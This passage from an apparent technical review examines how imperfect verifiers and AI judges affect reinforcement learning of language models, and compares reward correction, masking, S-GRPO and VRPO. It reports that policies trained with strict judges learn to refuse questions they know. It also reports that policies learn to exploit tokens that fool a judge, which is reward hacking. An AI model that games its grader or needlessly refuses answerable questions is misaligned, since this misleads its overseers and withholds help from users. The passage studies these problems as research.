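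A mask based on the judges' probabilities might do even less. The strictest judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected it because its acceptance threshold was above 98%. Two judges can both give an answer a very high probability of being right, and so barely disagree, but still reject it.

The policies trained with strict judges refused to give about as many answers they knew as policies trained with equally strict random rejections, but they concentrated these refusals on certain kinds of question. Overall accuracy and the share of refusals did not reveal this problem. Yue and Vance recommend counting a judge's rejections by kind of question before training, using answers that the untrained model gives consistently.

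The results come from short factual answers and mostly from strict judges, with two to six runs per setting. In a more natural setting, where each judge accepted as many answers as the answer key, Llama still refused about 40% of the former-capital questions when trained with two of the judges, and 3% and 7% with the other two. Individual runs with the two worse judges ranged from 10% to 68%. When Yue and Vance looked for a similar pattern in open-ended requests, the judges' rejections did not concentrate on any category. It is therefore unknown whether shared blind spots spread in the same way through rubric-based training.

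With a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, none of the six runs on these questions lost any former capitals. Models trained with a grader based on the untrained model's own majority answers earned about as much true reward as those trained with the answer key, and refused only about a tenth of the former capitals. But this grader worked less well where the model was confidently wrong, and setting its threshold safely required some labelled questions.

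### Judges that give equal scores

Two judges can also agree because both give nearly every answer the same high rating. A disagreement mask then removes nothing, even though the ratings contain no information. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for a reward that combines a judge's score for a piece of reasoning with another model's success rate when it uses that reasoning. If the judge's score is constant within a group, it only rescales and shifts the other part of the reward. GRPO's normalisation cancels both changes, so training proceeds as if there were no judge.

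*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. Its tie rate is the share of answer pairs in a group that have equal rewards. In a group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, a rate of 54%. The group still trains the policy because its rewards are not all equal. A second measure, the uniformity rate, is the share of groups in which all the rewards are equal.

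Two small models were trained on medical and scientific questions with two judges, and each trained model was tested on two sets of questions. When the judges scored each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, the tie rate fell in all eight training settings. The trained models' test scores were higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, which is weak evidence by itself, since 16 coin tosses give at least 10 heads 23% of the time. With the larger judge, however, the 0–10 scale led to higher test scores in seven of eight comparisons.

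The larger judge's accuracy fell when it used the 0–10 scale, even though the policies trained on its scores usually did better. Finer scores may help training by separating answers that a true-or-false mark would treat as equal. But the two accuracy figures are hard to compare, because Zhang and colleagues gave ratings partial credit for being close to the reference but required true-or-false marks to match it exactly.

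Fewer ties do not always mean better training. Judges that gave their verdict before explaining it produced the best policies in 12 of 16 comparisons with judges that explained first or not at all, but these judges did not consistently produce fewer ties. In one medical setting, putting the verdict first raised the tie rate from 36% to 44%, and both test scores still improved. Adding random numbers to the rewards would remove every tie without improving any judgment, so the tie rate alone cannot measure a judge's quality.

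Asking the judge about all criteria in one call saved money but increased ties. In the worst case, with a 3-billion-parameter judge on science questions, the share of groups with equal rewards rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. The policy's scores on the two science tests fell by only 1.1 and 2.2 points, perhaps because a tied group mostly wastes computation rather than pushing the policy in a wrong direction.

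Zhang and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy against the consensus of three stronger models, which is a reasonable substitute when no answer key exists. But if those models make the same mistakes as the judge, those mistakes count as correct.

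## Correcting or reweighting rewards instead of masking them

A developer who knows how often a verifier errs can keep every rollout and adjust the rewards. The idea comes from supervised learning, where Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 how to train a classifier without bias on labels that flip at known rates. In reinforcement learning, Everitt and colleagues analysed corrupted reward signals in 2017, and Wang and colleagues derived unbiased rewards from noisy ones for control tasks in 2020. Cai, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025).

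### The backward correction

Suppose that a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, whatever the question and wording. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The gap between them is 1 − a − b, which is Youden's index, J. The backward correction shifts and stretches each reward to restore the gap to 1:

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

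With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, an observed 1 becomes 1.5 and an observed 0 becomes −0.17. The verifier accepts a right answer 70% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, which is 1. It accepts a wrong answer 10% of the time, so that reward averages 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17, which is 0. A perfect verifier would give the same averages.

The correction makes individual rewards noisier. The standard deviation rises from 0.46 to 0.76 for a right answer and from 0.30 to 0.50 for a wrong one. The gap between the two averages grows by the same factor, so right answers are no easier to tell from wrong ones. When a + b is close to 1, the factor becomes very large, and a small error in the estimated rates has a very large effect.

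The correction doesn't change the direction of the average update either. Subtracting *a* lowers every output's reward by the same amount, which has no effect on the average update because probabilities must add up to 1. Dividing by *J* only increases the reward's weight relative to other terms in the objective, such as the penalty for drifting from a reference model.

### The forward correction

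The false-positive rate is often hard to measure, so Cai and colleagues propose a second method, the forward correction, which needs only b. It replaces the advantage with a weight of b for an accepted answer and b − 1 for a rejected one.

With b = 0.3, the weights are +0.3 and −0.7. The average weight for a right answer is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, so sampling one has no direct effect on average. The average weight for a wrong answer is 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6, so training lowers its probability, and the lost probability goes to right answers. The average update is 0.6 times the clean one, and the false-positive rate affects only this factor.

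Strictly, the direction of the average update doesn't depend on b either. The two weights equal the observed reward minus (1 − b), and subtracting any constant leaves the average update unchanged, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. The constant still affects the variance and the clipping. If the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time, the average observed reward is 0.16, and subtracting that average would give weights of +0.84 and −0.16. The forward weights are about three times as large in mean square, so they make the update noisier on hard prompts.

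Cai and colleagues estimate b during training through appeals. A rule-based checker grades every answer, and a random 10% of those it rejects go to TinyV, a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. Suppose the checker accepts 300 of 1,000 answers. TinyV rechecks 70 of the 700 rejected answers and reverses 6 verdicts, which suggests about 60 false negatives in all. The estimate of b is then 60/360, or about 17%. A moving average smooths the estimate from step to step.

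This assumes that every answer the checker accepts and every TinyV reversal is correct. If TinyV accepts wrong answers, the estimate of b will be too high. *Checking the Checkers* notes that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported.

### Why a linear correction can cancel

The obvious way to use the backward correction in GRPO is to correct the rewards first and compute advantages as usual. This achieves nothing. If every reward r in a group becomes cr + d, with c positive, then

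(cr + d − (c × mean + d)) / (c × standard deviation) = (r − mean) / standard deviation

In the group of eight with one accepted answer, the corrected reward is 1.5 for the accepted answer and −0.17 for each of the other seven. The mean is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.55, so the accepted answer has an advantage of +2.65, the same as before.

Cai and colleagues avoid the cancellation by not standardising within the group. Their backward version subtracts the average corrected reward of the other rollouts and divides by a fixed or slowly changing number. The subtraction removes the shift by a, so the error rates affect the result only through the division by J. Their forward version uses the two weights directly, without subtracting a group mean.

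Their comparison with ordinary GRPO therefore tests two changes at once, because the corrected runs use error rates and also drop the standardisation that magnifies rare errors.

### Results with the forward correction

Cai and colleagues trained four models on maths problems using a rule-based checker, whose errors were mostly false negatives. The table gives the average percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt across six benchmarks.

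| Training reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| AI judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Checker with appeals | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Appeals and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. With eight attempts per problem, it scored higher for only two of the four models.

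Appeals without the correction lowered the score for three models, even though appeals are meant to restore wrongly withheld rewards. On the smallest Qwen model, TinyV rechecked about 8% of rollouts and reversed 23% of those verdicts, so appeals changed fewer than 2% of all rewards. Because so few changes coincided with a drop of 1.5 points, gains of about two points are only moderate evidence that the correction helps.

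The gains were much larger with artificial noise. In one test, the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 17.6 without correction, 31.2 with the backward version and 31.9 with the forward version.

The uncorrected score is surprisingly low. It is below the untrained model's 20.3, even though J was 0.75 for some formats and 0.35 for others, and Rad and colleagues' policies still improved at J = 0.3. Standardisation may be part of the cause. At a false-positive rate of 20%, 83% of groups of eight wrong answers contain at least one accepted answer. If only one is accepted, GRPO gives it an advantage 3.02 higher than the others, whereas its forward weight is only 1 higher.

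Cai and colleagues also gave the forward correction wrong values of b, between 0.1 and 0.3 when the true rate was 0.2, and the scores hardly changed. They interpret this as robustness, but we would also expect it if most of the benefit came from dropping standardisation. A run with uncorrected rewards and no standardisation would help to separate the two explanations.

### Changing the divisor

Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, provides such a baseline. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou applied the backward correction to both Dr. GRPO and GRPO in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025; ICML 2026).

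In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/(1 − a − b). An optimiser such as Adam undoes most of the effect of a constant factor, so the correction mainly weakens the penalty for drifting from the reference model, relative to the reward. This can still be useful, because El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of GRPO, noise weakens the reward relative to this penalty and so lowers the policy's final accuracy.

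The table shows accuracy on GSM8K with randomly flipped rewards. With clean rewards, Qwen3-0.6B scored 74.3 and Llama-3.2-1B scored 65.7.

| a and b | Factor | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 1.25 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 1.43 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 2 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
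| 0.3 and 0.4 | 3.33 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 10 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

Qwen's results fit the theory well, since the gain grows with the factor. Llama's results do not, since a factor of 1.25 raised the model's accuracy by more than ten points and three of its corrected runs beat the clean one. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. But the corrected update matches the clean one on average and is noisier, so the derivation gives no reason to expect a better result. Each setting has only one score, so an unlucky clean run is just as plausible an explanation. An uncorrected run with a weaker penalty for drift would be a useful control.

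For GRPO, the correction needs a new divisor. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate how much the true rewards vary by taking the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting the part due to flips:

Z = variance of corrected rewards − [m × b(1 − b) + (1 − m) × a(1 − a)] / (1 − a − b)²

where m is the mean corrected reward in the group. They tested this on Qwen3-0.6B with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. The model scored 78.4 with clean rewards, 75.7 with noisy ones, 75.4 with the linear correction alone and 77.9 with the new divisor. The two middle scores are almost equal, as the cancellation argument predicts.

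The published algorithm's divisor, Z, also causes problems. It estimates a variance, whereas GRPO divides by a standard deviation, and it can be negative in small groups. At these error rates, a group of eight with one accepted answer has a Z of −0.09, because even if all eight answers were wrong, the verifier would accept more than one by mistake on average. Dividing by a negative number would reverse the sign of every advantage, so a working implementation needs a positive floor for Z.

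El Mansouri and colleagues also used real reward models with Dr. GRPO, counting positive scores as 1 and negative ones as 0. On GSM8K, one reward model accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones, and the correction raised Llama's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. With a second reward model, which accepted 22% of wrong answers and rejected 32% of right ones, it raised Llama's accuracy from 64.0% to 68.5%. Qwen gained 2.3 points with each. On the APPS programming problems, the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs and rejected 23% of right ones, and the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points. The abstract of *Noise-corrected GRPO* reports only the largest gain on each task, 6.7 and 1.5 points.

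The error rates were estimated on a fifth of the dataset, with half of the correct answers deliberately corrupted. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to recognise than these corrupted answers, and the error rates on its outputs can change during training. The appeals method tracks such changes, but this experiment used one pair of rates for the whole run.

### Giving lopsided groups less weight

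*Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces S-GRPO, which multiplies GRPO's advantages by a weight for each group. The method targets cases where flawed reasoning leads to a right answer or sound reasoning leads to a wrong one.

One such error does the most damage in a lopsided group. Suppose that the verifier rewards four answers out of eight and one of the four doesn't deserve it. Fixing the mistake would change the eight advantages by 3.55 in total. If the undeserved reward is the only one in the group, the total change is 5.29, or 49% more. (Shen and colleagues put the difference at up to 60%, which doesn't match their own formula.)

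S-GRPO assumes that each reward flips independently with probability p. If m is the share of the group with a reward of 1, the estimated true share is

t = (m − p) / (1 − 2p), limited to values from 0 to 1

and, apart from small constants that prevent division by zero, the weight is

w = (1 − 2p) × √( t(1 − t) / (m(1 − m)) )

This is the correlation between observed and true rewards. It is also the multiplier that brings the observed advantages closest to the true ones, measured by the average squared difference. For groups of eight, the formula gives these weights:

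| Rewarded answers | Weight at p = 0.10 | Weight at p = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

At p = 0.15, S-GRPO masks every group of eight with one or seven rewarded answers. The formula treats a lone reward as pure noise because one in eight is less than 15%. But if the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time, a rewarded answer has a 39% chance of being right and an unrewarded one has a 2% chance, so the mask discards useful information.

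When Shen and colleagues flipped individual rewards at random, GRPO learned more slowly at 10% noise and made no meaningful progress in the first 100 steps at 20%. S-GRPO kept improving in both cases. Shen and colleagues describe GRPO's failure as a collapse, but 100 steps may be too few to distinguish a collapse from slow learning. Rad and colleagues trained for 1,410 steps with a similar amount of noise, and their policy still improved.

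Without added noise, S-GRPO averaged 49.7% on four maths benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, compared with 46.3% for GRPO. The averages were 9.8% and 8.3% with Llama-3.2-3B, and 56.0% and 51.5% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The paper's abstract reports gains of 2.2 to 2.5 points over Dr. GRPO, but the Dr. GRPO scores for the two larger models come from an earlier paper rather than from new runs under the same conditions.

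Shen and colleagues tuned p and found that 0.15 worked best for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.10 for the 7-billion-parameter model. They did not measure how often right answers came from bad reasoning, so the results don't show that the weights match the actual noise. Giving more influence to balanced groups could help even if the rewards were perfect.

### A critic that resists noise

*VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) leaves the rewards alone and strengthens PPO's critic, as EasyPPO does by weighting the critic's loss. PPO's advantage is a weighted sum of temporal-difference errors, and a reward at the end of an answer directly enters only the last of them. If γλ is 0.95, a token 100 places before the end receives less than 1% of that last error. Most of the token's advantage comes from the critic's predictions, so a steady critic can protect it from a bad reward.

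However, the critic learns from the same noisy rewards, so it can also learn a persistent error in them. VRPO tries to prevent this in two ways. First, an information bottleneck makes the critic compress the text into a random vector and penalises it for the information it keeps. This penalty favours dropping details that don't help predict the reward. Second, a frozen language-model output layer turns the critic's internal state into next-token predictions, and extra losses on uncertain tokens keep the critic sensitive to the meaning of the text.

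In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on customer-service dialogues with a learned reward model, and GPT-4o graded the results out of 100.

| Method | Step 50 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6 | 36.2 |
| PPO | 88.2 | 40.1 |
| VRPO | 88.1 | 83.8 |

Responses kept getting longer during training with PPO and GRPO, but stayed at about the same length with VRPO. VRPO prevented a collapse, but the model still finished below the 85.9 it scored before this training. Stopping ordinary PPO at step 50 would have given an equally good model.

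The training labels for maths and science questions were majority votes among five of the model's own answers, so wrong labels stayed wrong. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 22.4% on seven tests before training, 14.4% after GRPO, 20.6% after PPO and 25.1% after VRPO. Five more solved problems on AIME account for 2.4 of VRPO's 2.7-point gain. Qwen3-8B rose from 34.6% to 38.1% with VRPO and stayed at about 35% with PPO and GRPO. In maths training with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where only 42% of the labels were right, every method lowered the model's average score, though VRPO lowered it the least.

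Zhu and colleagues tested the two parts of VRPO separately and together, training on majority votes for the test questions themselves. The average maths score was 38.5% with the bottleneck alone, 39.3% with the extra losses alone and 42.4% with both. Plain PPO reached 39.5% in the same setting, so neither part helped by itself. The combination may work for the reason they propose, but the tests are so small that a lucky run could also explain the three-point gain.

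### Error rates or warning signs

Reward correction requires error rates that apply to the outputs being compared. If the rates differ between questions but are the same for every answer in a group, the correction is linear within the group, so it can't change which answers the update favours unless J is negative. In Zhu and Kang's test, forward correction failed even with the true error rate, which shows that an average rate helps little when errors persist on particular questions.

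Using separate error rates for different kinds of output can change their ranking. With the rates from Cai and colleagues' format test, the backward correction would raise the reward for an accepted answer to 2.29 in the high-risk formats and 1.07 in the others. Right answers would then earn an average reward of 1 in every format, so the reward would not push the policy away from the high-risk ones. But the developer would have to measure the false-negative rate for each format. Cai and colleagues show in an appendix that constant-rate corrections leave a bias whenever errors depend on an answer's style as well as its correctness.

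A mask doesn't need error rates, but it needs a sign that a particular reward is unreliable, such as an answer cut off at the length limit. The verifier rejects all such answers, so a is 0, b is 1 and J is 0, and the backward correction would divide by zero. The developer can only leave these rewards out or find another way to grade the answers. Random flips leave no such sign, so a mask can't target them, but a correction can at least restore the strength of the reward.

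Errors that a policy can exploit are harder for both approaches to handle, because the error rate rises as the policy learns to exploit them. According to *Checking the Checkers*, nobody has tested the forward or backward correction against an exploitable false positive. The review describes more success with repairing the judge. Training the judge further on tokens known to fool it cut the average number of false positives during GRPO from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses they had caused. A new search still found tokens that fooled the repaired judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.
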